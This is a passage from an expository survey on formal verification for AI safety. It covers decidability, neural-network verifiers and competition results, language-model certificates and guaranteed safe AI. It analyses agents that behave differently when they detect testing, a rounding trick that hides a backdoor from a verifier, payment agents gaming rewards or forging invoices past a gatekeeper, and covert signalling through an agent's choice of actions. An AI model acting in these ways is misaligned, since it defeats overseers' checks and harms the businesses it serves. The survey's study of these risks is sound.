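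These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle measured how often they matter in 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each for 8 steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but running each for 128 steps missed none. But random programs are a poor guide to what an AI system will write, especially if its training rewards getting past the gatekeeper.

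A screening system doesn't have to classify every program correctly, because it may reject harmless programs that it isn't required to admit. It needs a test that it can always carry out, one that accepts every program it must admit and rejects every program it must refuse. The Linux kernel screens extensions called eBPF programs this way, rejecting any that it cannot prove safe.

### Behaviour that tests cannot distinguish

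Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what a developer can learn from tests alone. The obstacle here is missing evidence, so unlimited computing power would not remove it. The paper's theorem has three premises:

- The tests cover only finitely many interactions.
- The system's behaviour may depend on signs that it is in a test.
- Two hypotheses about the system predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction and different behaviour elsewhere.

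So no result of those tests can distinguish the two hypotheses. The third premise already contains most of this conclusion, and the argument doesn't need the second. But real systems easily meet the premises. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no test suite covers more than a tiny share of them.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. Guardrails surround a bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but after deployment they are there only half the time. Two agents pass every test. One always avoids the lava, but the other does so only when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

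Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result". It covers only what a tester can observe from outside. Someone who can read the second agent's program will find the line that counts guardrails, and a proof based on the program's text can cover layouts that no test included.

The paper also gives a bound that could help a tester. Suppose that test and use are equally likely, and let $I$ be the amount of information, measured in nats, that the system's observations give it about which of the two it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between test and use by at most

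$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

With $I = 0.005$, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. So a developer can make her tests more informative by making them look like ordinary use. For very rare failures, the resemblance would have to be almost perfect, because limiting the difference to one in a million would require $I$ to be no more than $5 \times 10^{-13}$.

### Building only systems that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can verify every AI system and propose building only systems that are certain to halt. They assume the developer has a *judge function*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input.

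A feed-forward neural network passes information through a fixed series of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation for each input and always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, the question is decidable, because someone could run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge to each output. But even a 28-by-28-pixel photograph with 256 shades of grey has 6,272 bits, and so about $10^{1888}$ possible versions. Melo and colleagues agree that such a check is not practical.

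Their more practical idea is to have the judge check each of the network's outputs. If the judge rejects one, the system instead returns a standard output that the judge accepts. The system can therefore never return a rejected output, whatever the network does, and the proof takes one line.

AI agents complicate this because they run a model repeatedly in a loop, and the loop might never end. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss what the agent does over many steps. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They add that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

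Halting is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety proof. The counter that adds 2 never halts, yet its proof takes three sentences. A program that deletes a file and then stops is unsafe even though it halts. A step limit makes safety decidable in principle, but by Pérez-Acle's result, deciding it can take as long as running the program to the limit. The proposal's advice to build systems from components with proven properties is more useful, and is close to what Kang and Kim recommend.

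### Decidable but expensive

Other theorems concern how much work a decidable question can require. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several, including one by Katz and colleagues (2017) about ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Each unit in such a network passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise. If we fix which units output 0, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. But 300 units allow up to $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, and a verifier may have to consider a great many of them.

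Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems quickly. An input that violates the specification is easy to check once somebody has found it, but a proof that no such input exists may be extremely long.

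Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be even harder to verify. Großmann, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) showed that verifying simple properties of one kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The result does not apply directly to current language models, because each attention step in that kind of transformer selects a single position in the text, while current models usually combine information from many positions.

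Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying the safety of a policy is coNP-complete, a level of difficulty associated with proving that no violation exists. Yao assumes that the system can implement any yes-or-no rule on a large set of inputs and that safety means no failure on any input. Partly on this basis, Yao calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible". Even if the complexity result is correct, it does not support that conclusion, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy in particular cases.

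Engineers verify real chip designs, for example, by model checking with a standard temporal logic, even though this problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. They choose designs and properties that their tools can handle, and sometimes a tool runs out of time before it reaches an answer. Complexity results therefore give reason to doubt a promise to verify every network quickly, but how large a network someone can verify in practice is an empirical question.

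### A different obstacle from specification gaming

All these theorems take the specification as given. Melo and colleagues assume the judge function exists and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Pérez-Acle treats the gatekeeper's requirements as fixed and known. Kang and Kim define a violation before they prove anything.

The theorems therefore concern how hard it is to verify that a program meets its specification, but a system that games its specification already meets it. Suppose undecidability and complexity were no obstacle, and a developer could instantly and correctly determine whether any program satisfied any formula. The program that returns an empty list would still pass if she had specified only that the output be in ascending order.

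## What has been proved about trained neural networks

The worst-case results do not determine how large a network people can verify in practice. It helps that a trained network is a fixed formula and that the developer has every number in it. But nobody chose those numbers with an invariant in mind, as a careful programmer might when writing code, so the verifier has no intended invariant to work from.

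### How a network verifier works

Most of the networks that people verify consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output 0 otherwise. A very small network with one such unit computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1) - x \qquad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Suppose the specification requires $f(x) \le 0.1$ for every allowed $x$. Trying values of $x$ can't prove this, because there are infinitely many. A verifier instead pushes the whole range of inputs through the formula:

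- $2x - 1$ lies between −1 and 1.
- $\max(0, 2x-1)$ lies between 0 and 1.
- $-x$ lies between −1 and 0.
- The sum therefore lies between −1 and 1.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification. For the sum to reach 1, $x$ would have to be 1 in one term and 0 in the other. Interval arithmetic does not track that both terms contain the same $x$.

The verifier can get better bounds by splitting the range where the unit switches on, at $x = 0.5$. Below that point the unit outputs 0, so $f(x) = -x$, which runs from 0 down to −0.5. Above it, $f(x) = 2x - 1 - x = x - 1$, which runs from −0.5 back up to 0. The true range is therefore −0.5 to 0, and the specification holds. The verifier needs the simplification as well as the split, because keeping separate intervals for $2x-1$ and $-x$ in the upper half would still give bounds of −1 to 0.5.

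Every further split can double the number of cases, so verifiers split as little as they can. A unit is *stable* if the bounds show that its input never changes sign, and a stable unit needs no split. For an unstable unit, the verifier can put straight lines above and below the ReLU function. Write $z = 2x - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{z+1}{2}.$$

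Subtracting $x$ throughout gives

$$(2\alpha - 1)\,x - \alpha \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 0.$$

The upper bound is exact without any split. The lower bound depends on the slope. Setting $\alpha = 0$ guarantees only that $f(x) \ge -1$, while $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the exact value, −0.5. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent and splits the cases that remain unsettled, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

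In a deep network, straight-line bounds are rarely exact, and they become looser with each layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this general kind can "make stupid mistakes" by overestimating what a network might do, but work well in practice.

If the specification had been $f(x) \ge -0.4$, no proof would exist, because $f(0.5) = -0.5$. Many tools look for a counterexample like this before they attempt a proof, by following the slope of the function towards the worst input. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, but in practice it may run out of time and return neither.

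### Resistance to small changes in the input

Researchers have most often tried to prove that a small change to an image does not change how a network classifies it. Without special training, image classifiers often fail this test, and changes too slight for a person to notice can turn one class into another. Let $c(x)$ be the class that the network gives to image $x$. The network is *locally robust* at an image $x_0$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

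$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; c(x) = c(x_0),$$

which means that changing every colour value by at most $\varepsilon$ leaves the class the same.

A classifier that puts every image in the same class satisfies this robustness property for every image and every radius, just as a sorting program that returns nothing satisfies a specification that only requires its output to be in order. To exclude such classifiers, researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which a network's classification is correct and provably stays the same within the radius.

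Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks with high certified accuracy to the 2026 competition. One of them, which sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, classifies 83.5 percent of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 66.0 percent when each colour value may change by 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps has an accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. Resistance to larger changes thus greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN reached no result for 2,994 of 60,000 images within 1,000 seconds each.

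Each of these proofs covers only images close to one particular image, so a new photograph needs a new proof. The proofs don't cover a rotated object or a different camera unless someone describes those changes in a formula. They take the correct class from a human label, because nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a cat".

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses robustness across all inputs rather than near a single input. Any classifier that uses more than one class has inputs right next to a boundary between classes, where a tiny change can change the result. A global requirement therefore has to exclude these inputs, for example by covering only those that the network classifies with high confidence.

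### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known verified networks belong to ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to help an unmanned aircraft avoid another aircraft. Its 45 networks have 300 ReLU units each. A network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

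Here people could write down part of what they wanted. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) states ten properties. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Ranges for the five inputs define "straight ahead" and "approaching", so a verifier can treat the property like the specification for $f$.

Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. When Katz and colleagues first tried them, the queries took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per query, and three tools settled all 186. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, which are inputs on which the network violates the property and which testing might never have found.

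But no one has proved from these properties that two aircraft will stay apart. Each property covers a single advisory at a single moment, so a series of advisories could satisfy all ten and still turn one aircraft left and then back into the other's path. To prove that the aircraft don't collide, one would also have to model how they respond to each advisory, what the intruder does, and how large the sensor errors can be.

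### The 2026 competition and its scoring

The annual competition best shows how far verification tools have come. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 queries, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had produced it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on Anthropic's models.

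The winner's results on some of the larger or less usual networks were as follows:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels leave the class the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to all pixels leave the class the same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
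| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variations on a sentence stay in the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |

VGG16 has about two thousand times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the vision transformers, yet the tool settled every query about it. One reason is that the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could already handle. Another is that the difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many of its units the permitted changes can switch on or off. Success on VGG16 therefore doesn't show that a tool can verify other networks with 138 million parameters, or prove a broader property of VGG16.

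The competition's scoring is itself a specification. A tool earns 10 points for correctly answering that a property holds and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Tools don't have to supply a proof, and the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so an answer of "holds" stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

One entrant, SobolBox, runs the network on many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. It never proves anything, and its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as unsound. The competition still counted 204 of them as verified properties, and SobolBox received only two penalties.

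On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT came first by returning "holds" for all 200 images, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. The benchmark leaves out nearly all images for which an attack succeeds, so a program that always returned "holds" would have earned the same score as ACT. ACT's answers may all be right, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and without proofs nobody can confirm the 77 answers that α,β-CROWN could not reproduce.

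Two benchmarks in the competition address this weakness. One consists of logical puzzles whose answers the designer knows, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that another program can check, so that an unsupported "holds" would not count.

### Proofs that rounding defeats

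A verifier may also prove a property correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas a computer rounds. Suppose part of a network computes

$$(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

With real numbers the result is $x$. But the usual 32-bit format keeps only 24 binary digits, and 16,777,216 is $2^{24}$, so there is no room for an $x$ between 0 and 1. The computer drops it and returns 0. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would still prove that the output equals $x$.

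Someone who supplies a network can exploit this difference to hide a backdoor, which changes the network's behaviour when a trigger is present. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a leading complete verifier computed, and showed how to add a backdoor that the verifier missed entirely. In their attack, the verifier's own calculations were also subject to rounding. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

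Ordinary trained networks have a milder form of the problem. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard started with images for which a verifier had certified a network as only just robust. They then found altered versions of these images, within the certified radius, that the network classified differently when it was run.

In both cases the theorem about real numbers is true, or would be if the verifier calculated exactly, but the formal model does not match the machine. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at every step, and at least one competition entrant, PyRAT, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the proof has to cover every order the deployed system might use.

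The competition also needed a rule for rounding. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is itself a rounded calculation, so the answer in a borderline case depends on the software.

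### Controllers with certificates

A controller acts on a physical system again and again, so a useful guarantee has to cover all future steps. Researchers reduce this to a claim about one step by finding a suitable function of the system's state. To prove stability, they look for a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. They then show that each step lowers it,

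$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t),$$

for every state other than the target in a region where $V$ is below some limit $c$. A system that starts in that region can never leave it, since leaving would require $V$ to rise, and under mild conditions it approaches the target. For a cart that moves halfway to the origin at each step, the distance from the origin is such a function.

A *safety certificate* works similarly. It defines a set of states that contains no forbidden state and that the system cannot leave in a single step, so membership in the set is an invariant. Researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. They then combine the controller, the certificate and a model of the physics into one formula, and a network verifier can use bound propagation and splitting to check that no step leaves the set.

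The systems in the 2026 competition were small. One benchmark concerns a four-rotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables, and the network has 275 parameters. The 80 queries test whether the stability condition holds in various regions between two levels of $V$. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Another benchmark has 12 networks with safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The three best tools proved six certificates and refuted the other six. These failures are a good argument for verification, since training had produced certificates that looked plausible but were wrong.

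The drone benchmark simulates physics with a small neural network trained to approximate how a drone moves. The theorem is about a controller that flies this simulated drone. Applying the theorem to a real drone would require bounding the approximation's error and accounting for wind, worn rotors and sensor delays.

Verification is harder when a system relies on a camera. In a benchmark about an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the formula that the tools check has 203,000 parameters and includes a network that generates artificial images of the taxiway. The tools showed that the controller stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear one in 59 of 60 cases. The result covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a taxiway in snow.

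The certificates also cover only a small part of what the operator wants. A drone certified as stable returns to its hovering point even if the operator wanted it to make a delivery.

### Why temporal-logic objectives do not rescue reinforcement learning

Certificates require a model of the physics, and developers often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Some researchers have proposed replacing the reward with a formula in temporal logic. In the boat race, the developer could require $\Diamond\,\mathit{finish}$, meaning that the boat eventually crosses the line, and circling in the lagoon would earn no credit. This removes one gap between the objective and the intention, but it makes learning much harder to guarantee.

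Researchers usually want a guarantee that a learning algorithm will, after $N$ samples, return a policy that satisfies the objective almost as often as the best possible policy. The developer chooses the largest acceptable difference, $\varepsilon$, and the acceptable probability, $\delta$, that the algorithm fails to return such a policy. She must be able to calculate $N$ in advance from $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the objective and the number of states and actions. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted rewards, where later rewards count less.

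They don't for "eventually reach the goal", as a small example shows. A robot must choose between two doors and can't come back. Behind the first door, it reaches the goal with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Behind the second, it never reaches the goal. If $p$ is greater than 0, however small, a robot that takes the first door will eventually reach the goal with probability 1.

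Now suppose the algorithm may use a million samples and $p$ is one in a billion. The robot has about a 99.9 percent chance of never seeing the goal during training, in which case the two doors look exactly alike. Whatever rule it then uses to choose, it takes the wrong door at least half the time either in this world or in the one with the doors swapped. A larger sample doesn't help, because for any $N$ the developer fixes beforehand, there is a world with a still smaller $p$.

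Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning for General LTL Objectives Is Intractable* that an algorithm with this guarantee exists for an objective exactly when the objective is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has satisfied it. Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan (2021) showed in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no such algorithm exists for safety objectives such as "never hit anyone". The two doors illustrate this too, if the rare event is a collision rather than success. Alur and colleagues also proved that certain ways of translating temporal formulas into rewards cannot work in general.

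"Reach the goal within 1,000 steps" is finitary, so the result does not apply to it. With this limit, even the better door in the example succeeds only about once in a million attempts, so either choice is within the tolerance and the algorithm meets its guarantee without learning which door is right. Discounted versions of temporal logic can avoid the result in the same way. Another way to avoid it is to assume more about the world. If the developer knows that $p$ is either 0 or at least 0.001, then 10,000 failures in a row are enough to identify the wrong door, because the probability that the right door would fail that many times in a row is less than 1 in 20,000.

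Each of these workarounds has a drawback for a developer who wants to avoid gaming. The objective "hit nobody during the first 1,000 steps" permits a collision at step 1,001, so she has made her specification learnable by weakening it. A lower bound on $p$ is an assumption about the environment that she can't confirm from the samples.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that training alone will produce a policy close to the best one in every environment. They do not show that learning from temporal formulas fails in ordinary cases, where important events are seldom as rare as one in a billion, and they do not rule out verifying a finished policy against a known model.

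### Proofs of accuracy built from an understanding of the network

A verifier that knows nothing about how a network works has to treat every unit alike. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find out what algorithm a network has learned, and some researchers use its findings to shorten proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the theorems concern average performance. For a network $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs $t$ with correct answers $l$, and a score $f$, they have the form

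$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\bigl[f(l, M(t))\bigr] \ge b.$$

With $f$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this guarantees an accuracy of at least $b$.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. An attention head computes weights that set how much each input number contributes to the output. In these networks, the weight roughly triples when a number goes up by 1, so the largest number dominates, and the rest of the network copies it to the output.

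The network has 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average, and takes about $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses the network's division into separate paths has to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about 30 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent. A proof that uses more of the explanation of how the network works takes about two million operations but guarantees only 70.2 percent.

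The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small, noise-like irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. If ten components each contribute an error of up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total error of 1, even if the errors nearly always cancel. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of worst-case errors as a key obstacle to applying the method to larger networks.

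In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) applied the approach to another task. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into a third. The proof ran three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had convinced researchers but yielded no useful guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, because a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound.

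A bound on average accuracy gives incomplete protection against gaming. A guarantee of 95.3 percent allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and these could all be on inputs that somebody cares about. The theorem also requires a formula for the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most tasks people give a language model.

### What has been proved about language models

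Text is harder for verifiers to handle than images. Small changes in colour values give a continuous range of nearby images, which a verifier can enclose in a box. Text consists of separate words or word pieces, called *tokens*. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which analyses the classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests, notes that token sequences have no comparably convenient neighbourhoods and that exact solvers are too slow for deep transformers.

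Researchers avoid the first problem by working with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its input. The verification competition includes two sentence classifiers that use this approach, one of which recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts a sentence and several variations of it into embeddings, and the verifier checks whether a classifier with 4,000 parameters gives the same result everywhere in a box around them. The proof does not cover the language model, so the embedding of a new rewording may fall outside the box.

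Several of the certificates reported in 2026 concern versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied whether the token an attention head weights most heavily can change when every number in the embeddings may shift by up to $\varepsilon$. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) that respond to a repeated name. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, Zhang and colleagues certified one of these heads as stable for all 60 test sentences and the other for only one. Inspecting single inputs had not revealed this difference.

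However, even shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 span only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest one-token substitution. A certificate at that radius therefore covers no text other than the original sentence.

The results for deeper layers are also not quite proofs. Zhang and colleagues approximate the layers by a linear function and need a bound on the error. They have a formula for a safe bound, but in practice they estimate the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They call all their results sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. That is good evidence, but a proof has to cover the worst case, which a sampled estimate can miss. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 percent of the cases, at about 45 minutes per case. A search for violations found none in 90.9 percent of the cases, so many of the uncertified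 ones may also be stable.

To interpret a language model, researchers often train a simpler network to stand in for one of its layers, with internal features that people can label. The labels are useful only if the stand-in computes nearly the same thing as the layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper bounds on the difference between the two for GPT-2, over a set of possible internal states. They also report results for other models, the largest of which is a version of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. In one GPT-2 layer, taking the verifier's bounds into account when training the stand-in reduced the upper bound by about 90 percent.

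Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed. This instability comes partly from the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. Ladner and Althoff also explain that stable features are not enough on their own, because a stand-in that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model.

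Their verifier can't yet carry a set of inputs through all of GPT-2, so they construct the set of internal states separately at each layer, from examples of reworded sentences. A rewording not among the examples may produce a state outside the set, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a framework for bounding the probability that a model produces a harmful answer. This is possible because a language model assigns an exact probability to every continuation of a prompt. If someone lists answers that together have a probability of 97 percent and judges them all harmless, the probability of a harmful answer is at most 3 percent. But this simple version covers only one prompt at a time and requires a reliable judgement of what is harmful, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

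*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers to simpler machines that are easier to analyse, as a step towards verification. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current formal verification methods apply only to small networks, and that most defences for language models, including training from human feedback, have no provable guarantees. Based on recent progress in bounding methods, it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That seems reasonable for properties that resemble local robustness, since those have a formula. The prediction seems much less safe for "gives honest answers", because that property has no formula for even a faster verifier to check.

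Cryptographers have also proved that GPT-2 outputs came from running the model correctly, which is a different kind of statement from these and easy to confuse with them. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), a system named zkGPT can produce such a proof in under 25 seconds, and the proof takes up about 101 kilobytes. A customer who pays for a particular model could use the proof to check that the provider did not substitute a cheaper one, but not to check the quality of the answer.

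## Proving narrower claims about what an AI system does

Nobody has a formula for "gives honest answers", but developers can often write one for part of what they want. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The owner can't formalise "handle our bills sensibly", so she looks for something smaller to prove:

- The company never pays out more than £5,000 in a day. This is a safety property of the whole system.
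- Every payment settles an approved invoice that the company hasn't already paid. A separate program, the *gatekeeper*, blocks any payment that arrives without a proof of this.
- Whenever the agent reports how much the company owes, it attaches a proof that the figure is correct. The owner can check the proof without trusting the agent.

### A safety property of the whole system

The owner can prove the daily limit without studying the agent. Every payment passes through a short program that keeps a running total, resets it to 0 at midnight, and refuses any payment that would take it above £5,000. "The total is at most £5,000" is then an invariant, whatever the agent requests. The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to make payments, so it fails if the agent can obtain the owner's bank password.

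The limit rules out any gaming that would cost more than £5,000 in one day, but not gaming that would cost less. If training rewarded the agent for the number of payments it makes, the agent could split one bill into fifty payments or pay the same supplier twice. An agent that never pays anybody would also stay under the limit. £5,000 a day adds up to £150,000 over thirty days, so the owner may want a monthly limit too.

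### A gatekeeper that admits only proved actions

Unlike a daily limit, a gatekeeper can restrict who gets the money. Steve Omohundro describes the general scheme in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann. The AI system may run any computation, but it must supply a proof that its proposed solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little compute, and lets only proved solutions affect the world. Nobody has to verify the network that produced them, which for a large language model is far beyond current tools. Since safety is undecidable in general, a gatekeeper that never admits a harmful program must also reject some harmless ones, but the AI system can usually propose something else.

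An agent might persuade a human reviewer or another language model to approve a forbidden payment, but this doesn't work on a proof checker. However, the gatekeeper's rule refers to the company's records, so an agent that can add an invoice to those records, or trick an employee into approving a false one, can prove that its payment is allowed. Actions that are each permitted can also have a combined result that nobody wants. For example, the agent might pay every supplier early and leave the company unable to pay wages. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover the bank balance as well as each payment.

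The agent's freedom to choose among permitted actions is also a risk. If 1,000 payment schedules would all pass the gatekeeper's check, the agent's choice can carry about 10 bits of information, perhaps to another AI system that sees the payments. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The agent can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys a single bit. A commenter points out that the time or energy the agent uses could still carry a message.

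Few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable solution. The owner could create such a task by asking for the cheapest schedule and setting a rule for breaking ties. But proving that no cheaper schedule exists is usually much harder than proving that a schedule is acceptable.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this strategy to AI systems that act in the physical world. They define *guaranteed safe AI* as a family of approaches that give a system a quantitative safety guarantee by means of three components:

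- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. It belongs to the verifier, not to the agent.
- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. Ideally, people would settle the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.
- The *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

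Seshia, a co-author, had earlier proposed a similar scheme of system, environment and property. The new definition adds that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the daily payment limit, are at level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. In their view, a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where a developer can calculate how much of the system's behaviour her search has not yet covered. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof that people can read.

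To discourage gaming, a safety specification must be possible to satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimise it further. A payments agent gains nothing by staying further below the daily limit, whereas the agent in the boat race could always score more points by going round again. But a payments agent usually has another objective too, which it may pursue in any way the specification permits. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable when a system with strong planning abilities works against it.

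### Modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world precisely enough for a proof to cover them. Engineers used formal verification on the Perseverance lander's software, and the lander reached Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software, so even flawless software would leave most of the risk.

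Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the whole body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model in which a machine's temperature can be anything below 50 degrees is enough to prove that the machine never reaches 60. Researchers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*, because it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't.

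Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on her post, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. A sound model always exists, because a model in which anything can happen is sound, but that model proves nothing about safety. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can allow for everything that could really happen and still rule out enough to prove something about safety. Only worked examples can settle that.

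For DNA synthesis, Ammann suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by comparing each protein it encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. The test would also block some useful gene therapies. Even if passing it proved that a virus couldn't infect people, that wouldn't prove the DNA was harmless, because, as Dickson notes, someone could also insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

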